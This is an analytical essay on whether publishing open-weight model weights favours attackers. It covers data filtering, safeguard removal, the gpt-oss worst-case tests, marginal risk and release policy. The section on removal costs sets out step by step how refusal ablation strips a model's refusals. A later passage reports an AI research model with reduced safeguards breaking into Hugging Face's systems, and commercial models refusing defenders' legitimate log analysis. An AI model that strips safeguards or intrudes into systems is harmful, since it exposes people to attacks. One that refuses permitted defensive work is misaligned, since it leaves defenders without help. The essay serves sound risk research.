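In October 2026 Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2.5, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about three trillion parameters, and reported that it had removed cybersecurity material from the training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, confirms that Moonshot did no new pretraining. This was therefore not pretraining filtering in the full sense, because the model still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking during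 pretraining.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its models getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training, although it had not set out to teach them this. Moonshot says it traced the ability to security content in the mid-training data, which is text used between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general programming tasks.

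Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. As Maier notes, the released version was still substantially better at this than K3, and outsiders can't check the result because the test is Moonshot's own.

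The removal may have achieved so little for at least two reasons. Security text from the original pretraining could have been enough to sustain the ability. Alternatively, writing an exploit may depend mostly on reading code closely, tracking what happens in memory and trying things until something works, all of which the model also learns from ordinary programming. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is the main one, a stricter filter from the start of pretraining wouldn't have helped much unless it also removed the programming data that makes the model worth using.

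Facts are easier to filter out of pretraining data than skills. A fact usually comes from a small set of documents that a filter can find, and the model won't learn it from the rest of the data. Skills are harder to remove this way because almost all of the training data contributes a little to them.

Filtering is even less suited to removing a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, since that willingness requires no particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text with toxic and otherwise harmful content filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Earlier studies had found that this kind of filtering, followed by safety training, could make a model more vulnerable to some jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need some exposure to toxic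 text to learn to avoid producing it, whereas it can refuse to explain how to modify a virus without knowing how to do it. This conjecture fits both sets of results.

A developer who filters pretraining data still has to train the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested whether this training works for a subject the model has barely seen, by training their 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

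Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same lack of knowledge makes finer distinctions difficult. Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who had filtered out both could not easily allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

Refusals trained this way are presumably as easy to remove as any others. But someone who removes them from a model whose pretraining data was well filtered will get answers like the one about bone cysts until they also supply the missing knowledge.

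## Does cheap removal favour attackers of open models?

The low cost of removing refusals looks like a reason not to publish a powerful model's weights. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. An attacker can remove a model's safety behaviour at little cost.
2. Defenders can't restore it in copies they don't run.
3. The altered model keeps its dangerous abilities.
4. Those abilities add to what attackers could already get.
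5. No other defence makes up for the addition.

If all five are true, publishing the weights helps attackers more than defenders. The first three are true of most current open-weight models, though each has exceptions. Whether the last two are true depends on the subject, the attacker and the date, so the argument is much stronger for some releases than for others.

None of the premises involves the ratio between the number of examples needed to remove safety behaviour and the number needed to restore it. Even if removal took 100 examples and restoration took one, an attacker could still download 100 harmful examples in a minute, and defenders could not apply the repair to the attacker's copy.

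### What removal costs an attacker

Ten to a hundred harmful examples remove most refusals from many models, and the fine-tuning that did so for Kimi K2.5 cost less than $500 in computing. Another method, refusal ablation, needs no training examples at all. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, include it in their software for testing open-weight models. It works as follows:

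1. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, and average the activations at each layer for each set.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a candidate "refusal direction" for each layer.
3. Test the effect of removing each direction, and keep the one that lowers the refusal rate most without changing how the model answers harmless prompts.
4. Edit the weight matrices so that they can no longer write anything along that direction.

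If $r$ is the chosen direction and $W$ a weight matrix, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \frac{r r^{\top}}{\lVert r \rVert^2} W.$$

If $r$ pointed along the first coordinate, for example, the edit would set the first row of $W$ to zero and leave the other rows unchanged.

Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so not every user will become an attacker even when removal takes few resources. The largest models are also hard to run and modify. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their own software to remove safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on eight high-end GPUs, and wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed version.

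But only one person or team has to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can do this and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Later users don't have to repeat the removal, but they still bear the cost of running a very large model unless someone hosts the altered version for them.

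In Commey's analysis, removable refusals are still better than no safeguards if the casual misuse they deter would do more harm than they do by obstructing legitimate work. Nobody has good measurements of either harm.

For cyberattacks, there may be little safety behaviour to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models from 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found that safeguards hardly interfered, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but asking again a few times overcame this. Kimi K3 later helped British and American government testers develop exploits without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

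### Fine-tuning services, hosted models and private copies

Whether a low data cost of restoration helps defenders depends on who runs the copy.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, so it can repair each customer's copy before the customer uses it. Ten examples were enough to do this for GPT-4.1. The small number matters because the company can't easily tell which customers are malicious. If one job in 10,000 is an attempt to remove refusals, the company may have to repair all 10,000 copies to stop it. That is practical if each repair takes ten examples, but hard to justify if each takes 10,000. The repair also has to be the last step, because a customer who can train the repaired copy again can repeat the attack. Any over-refusal that the repair causes will affect honest customers too.

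**A company hosting a downloaded model.** Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to customers as a chatbot. The bank wants to keep the model's refusals, and its customers can send text but can't change the weights. The bank is most likely to lose the refusals by accident, through ordinary fine-tuning or by adopting a variant that someone else has altered. A few dozen safety examples may repair the damage, and the bank can add an outside filter that customers can't switch off. But it has to notice the problem first. Tse and colleagues point out that if the original developer finds a fault and publishes a correction, it helps only the companies that install it. If a repair takes only ten examples, the bank can make it without waiting for the developer.

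Someone who downloads a model for private use, to get answers it would normally refuse, has no reason to restore the refusals. Control over the weights matters in this case, but since nobody will restore the refusals, it makes no difference how much data that would take compared with removing them.

A copy can move between categories. If the owner of a private copy uploads it to a public hub, the hub can delete the upload but not the copies people have already downloaded. A hub may not recognise that a variant is prohibited, because developers' restrictions on use don't reliably carry over to altered versions.

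The second premise would be false if developers could give the model safeguards that survive retraining. In other teams' tests, the best safeguards so far have failed after several hundred training steps, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal more laborious. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that a chip can run or modify them only with the developer's authorisation. This would give the developer some control over private copies, but it would take away much of what people mean by an open model, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

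### What the model can do after removal

A model that complies with everything is not dangerous if it gives useless answers. Dombrowski and colleagues, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore measure compliance and knowledge together:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = A \times C.$$

Here $C$ is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model complies with, and $A$ is its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. For biology, the researchers used another language model to generate the requests, which are 283 questions about biological weapons. They read each WMDP answer from the probabilities the model gives to the four options, so a tendency to refuse doesn't lower $A$.

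The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance rate after removal, minus the same product before removal. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests, although Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or refusal ablation, the rate rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama and 85% for the largest, and removal hardly changed it. For a model with 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% raises the product from about 0.04 to 0.81.

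In both families the gap widened with size. Larger models were more accurate to begin with, so the gap would widen even if removal worked equally well at every size. The widening therefore doesn't show that larger models are easier to alter. The product also understates the growth, because guessing gives 25% on WMDP. An increase from 55% to 85% multiplies the raw score by about 1.5 but doubles the part above guessing.

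Multiplying two averages can mislead in other ways. Suppose a model complies with half of all dangerous requests and could answer 60% of them correctly. The product is 30%, but the true share of requests that get a correct answer could be anywhere from 10%, if the model complies mostly with requests it would answer incorrectly, to 50%, if it complies only with those it would answer correctly. WMDP questions are also harmless in themselves, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones.

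Removing safety behaviour sometimes makes a model's other answers worse. On harmless trivia questions, a judge model rated the fine-tuned Llamas' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation caused almost no loss. An attacker who chooses the method carefully can therefore keep most of the model's knowledge.

The main exception to the third premise is a model that never learned the dangerous material, such as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on filtered data. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can recover part of an ability removed by filtering, so filtering alone isn't sufficient.

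### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

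They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to do specialist exercises, such as finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles, mostly from hacking competitions.

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one test of long written answers about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, about 20%. It still scored below experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3, also tested without refusals, scored higher than the altered gpt-oss on three of the four biology tests and one point lower on the fourth.

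The cybersecurity training achieved little. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it usually struggled with general skills such as managing time and using tools. Neither the original nor the altered version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of its biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

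This is a much better test than asking the released model harmful questions, which would have produced that reassuring zero. But the result isn't a true upper limit, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also left the competing open-weight models unaltered, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The nonprofit SecureBio helped with four further biology tests, but OpenAI designed most of the evaluation and had an interest in the result.

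The tests also gave some evidence that filtering out only half the text on a subject does much less than removing all of it. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

A result from August 2025 is weak evidence about current releases. AISI's tests in July 2026 included a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI used GLM-5.2 unmodified and made no special effort to improve its performance, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better.

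### What release adds

Marginal risk is the additional risk from publishing a model's weights, compared with a world where attackers have only closed models and older technologies. In symbols, it is the expected harm with release minus the expected harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing it. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, the assessor should:

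1. specify the threat, including who the attacker is;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. examine the defences that already exist;
4. present evidence of the additional risk from releasing the weights;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research couldn't establish how much open models add to the risk of misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also argued that this marginal risk was low in some cases. A model that answers every harmful question still adds very little risk if its answers only repeat what a search engine finds in seconds.

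Models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison needs current figures. AISI compares the release dates of open and closed models that perform similarly on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score.

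| Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |

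The gap AISI found on cyber tasks had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's researchers treat the network simulations as weaker evidence because there are only a few of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general gap is small, but its gap in hacking may be larger because Moonshot removed security material from the model's later training.

The fourth premise can hold even though open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A new open-weight model may do only what a closed model could do months ago, but the closed model comes with monitoring, filters and the threat of a closed account. An attacker may be able to get past these, but has to keep doing so, and the company may notice. The altered open-weight model should therefore be compared with what the attacker can actually get from the closed one. The comparison should also include price. At advertised rates, AISI put the cost of a long run of its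 network simulation at about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The gap also determines how long defenders have to prepare, so a shrinking gap gives them less time. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

#### Who gains from release

Marginal risk depends heavily on which attacker the assessor has in mind. Commey models this by supposing that each group would eventually find an adequate substitute for the withheld model, by stealing one, building one or waiting for a competitor's release. If a group finds substitutes at rate $\lambda$ per year and the model is worth $q$ to it, the expected capability that immediate release adds at time $t$ is

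$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The exponential is the probability that the group would still have no substitute at that time. With $t$ at one year and $q$ at 1, release adds 0.02 for a state agency that would need three months on average to get a substitute ($\lambda = 4$), 0.61 for a small company's security team that would need two years ($\lambda = 0.5$), and 0.90 for a lone criminal who would need ten years ($\lambda = 0.1$). These waiting times are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones, and a release date alone doesn't show when a given group could use a model.

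The formula suggests that withholding a model hinders the most capable attackers least. It is a greater hindrance to people who have no alternative to the model, and some of them are defenders. But release could still help a state agency more than a small security team if the model is far more useful to the agency.

Small increases also accumulate. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's ability by 7% over the previous one, that ability nearly doubles, even though each step looks minor. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

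### Defences outside the model

Defenders also get better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

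A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability $p$, and the attacker independently finds each with the same probability. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

$$100\,p\,(1-p).$$

This is 9 when $p$ is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. Better tools help the attacker at first, but eventually the defender finds almost everything.

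The example assumes that fixing a flaw is instant. In practice, someone has to check the patch, distribute it and persuade people to install it, and many systems run old software for years. If AI speeds up finding flaws but not installing patches, defenders may take a long time to get past the peak. The result is therefore a reason to expect that defence could win in the long run, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

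Open-weight models can help defenders directly. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the company that runs the model hub, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. As Commey recounts, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. This also kept sensitive records away from outside companies.

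The case gives open weights only limited support. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause of the break-in was one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, rather than an open-weight model or an ordinary commercial service. No one tested how well the staff could have managed without GLM-5.2. A commercial provider could also meet much of the same need by offering identified emergency teams a version with fewer refusals. Still, the incident shows that refusals can obstruct defenders in an emergency. If defenders use an open-weight model and it also refuses, they can remove the refusals as easily as an attacker can.

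Defenders have fewer such opportunities in biology. They can't fix human vulnerability to a virus by distributing a patch, as a software company can fix a bug. But a person with a dangerous design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and defenders can intervene there. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This screening applies to the order, whether the customer used a closed model or an altered open one. However, even a defence outside the model can weaken as models improve. One of the tasks in *ABC-Bench* is to evade such screening, and the researchers want developers to prevent every model from doing so.

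The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for biological weapons than for software flaws in well-maintained systems, but the evidence does not settle it in either case.

Even if all five premises hold for a particular model, publishing it could still be worthwhile. Outside researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including most of the fine-tuning experiments that showed how easily refusals can be removed. Companies and hospitals can run the model on their own machines, so their sensitive data stays there and nobody can withdraw a model they depend on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without a signal. These last two examples use specialised or very small models, so they are weak reasons to release the most powerful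 ones.

### Choosing a release policy

A developer can respond to the argument in several ways, and can combine most of them.

Testing a model as if its safeguards were already gone makes sense under almost any view of openness. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, consider worst-case fine-tuning necessary before release. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add controls later. In their scheme, full release is acceptable only if the risk from altered versions is also broadly acceptable. But the results of such tests depend on the testers' skill. A test that fails to bring out an ability makes the model look safer than it is, and a better method discovered after release can change the assessment when it is too late to withdraw the weights.

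Filtering the training data directly weakens the third premise and still works on private copies, though it works better for hazardous facts than for hacking skills. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they can't, a capable open-weight model will still be able to do some harm after any filtering.

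Staged release uses time instead. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A delay like this helps only if defenders use it. Commey assumes that selected defenders put protection in place at rate $\mu$ and that attackers find a substitute at rate $\lambda$. With a window of $\tau$ years before public release, the probability that a defender finishes before attackers have access is

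$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A one-year window between hosted access and the release of weights succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, the same window succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access, a window that would succeed about 7% of the time even under the baseline's assumptions.

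Withholding the weights preserves the most control, because the developer can still publish them later. The fact that a release can't be reversed is the strongest reason for caution when the tests are uncertain. But one company's restraint does little if a competitor soon publishes something similar, and it keeps the weights from defenders as well as attackers. Withholding is therefore most valuable for a model well ahead of every open alternative, in a field where defence is slow. The developer can still give vetted researchers access without a public download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach of this kind.

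Accepting the risk is reasonable when altered versions would add little to what people can already get, which is probably true of most small models. It is harder to justify when the developer has tested only the version that refuses, or assumes that someone else will release a similar model anyway. If several developers make that assumption, together they can increase the risk by more than any of them would have accepted alone.

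Commey also compared four policies: permanent control, a period of early access for defenders, open release with safeguards and open release with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each policy was best in some cases. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. These percentages show how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how quickly defenders turn access into protection and how many attackers have no other source. The percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the model.
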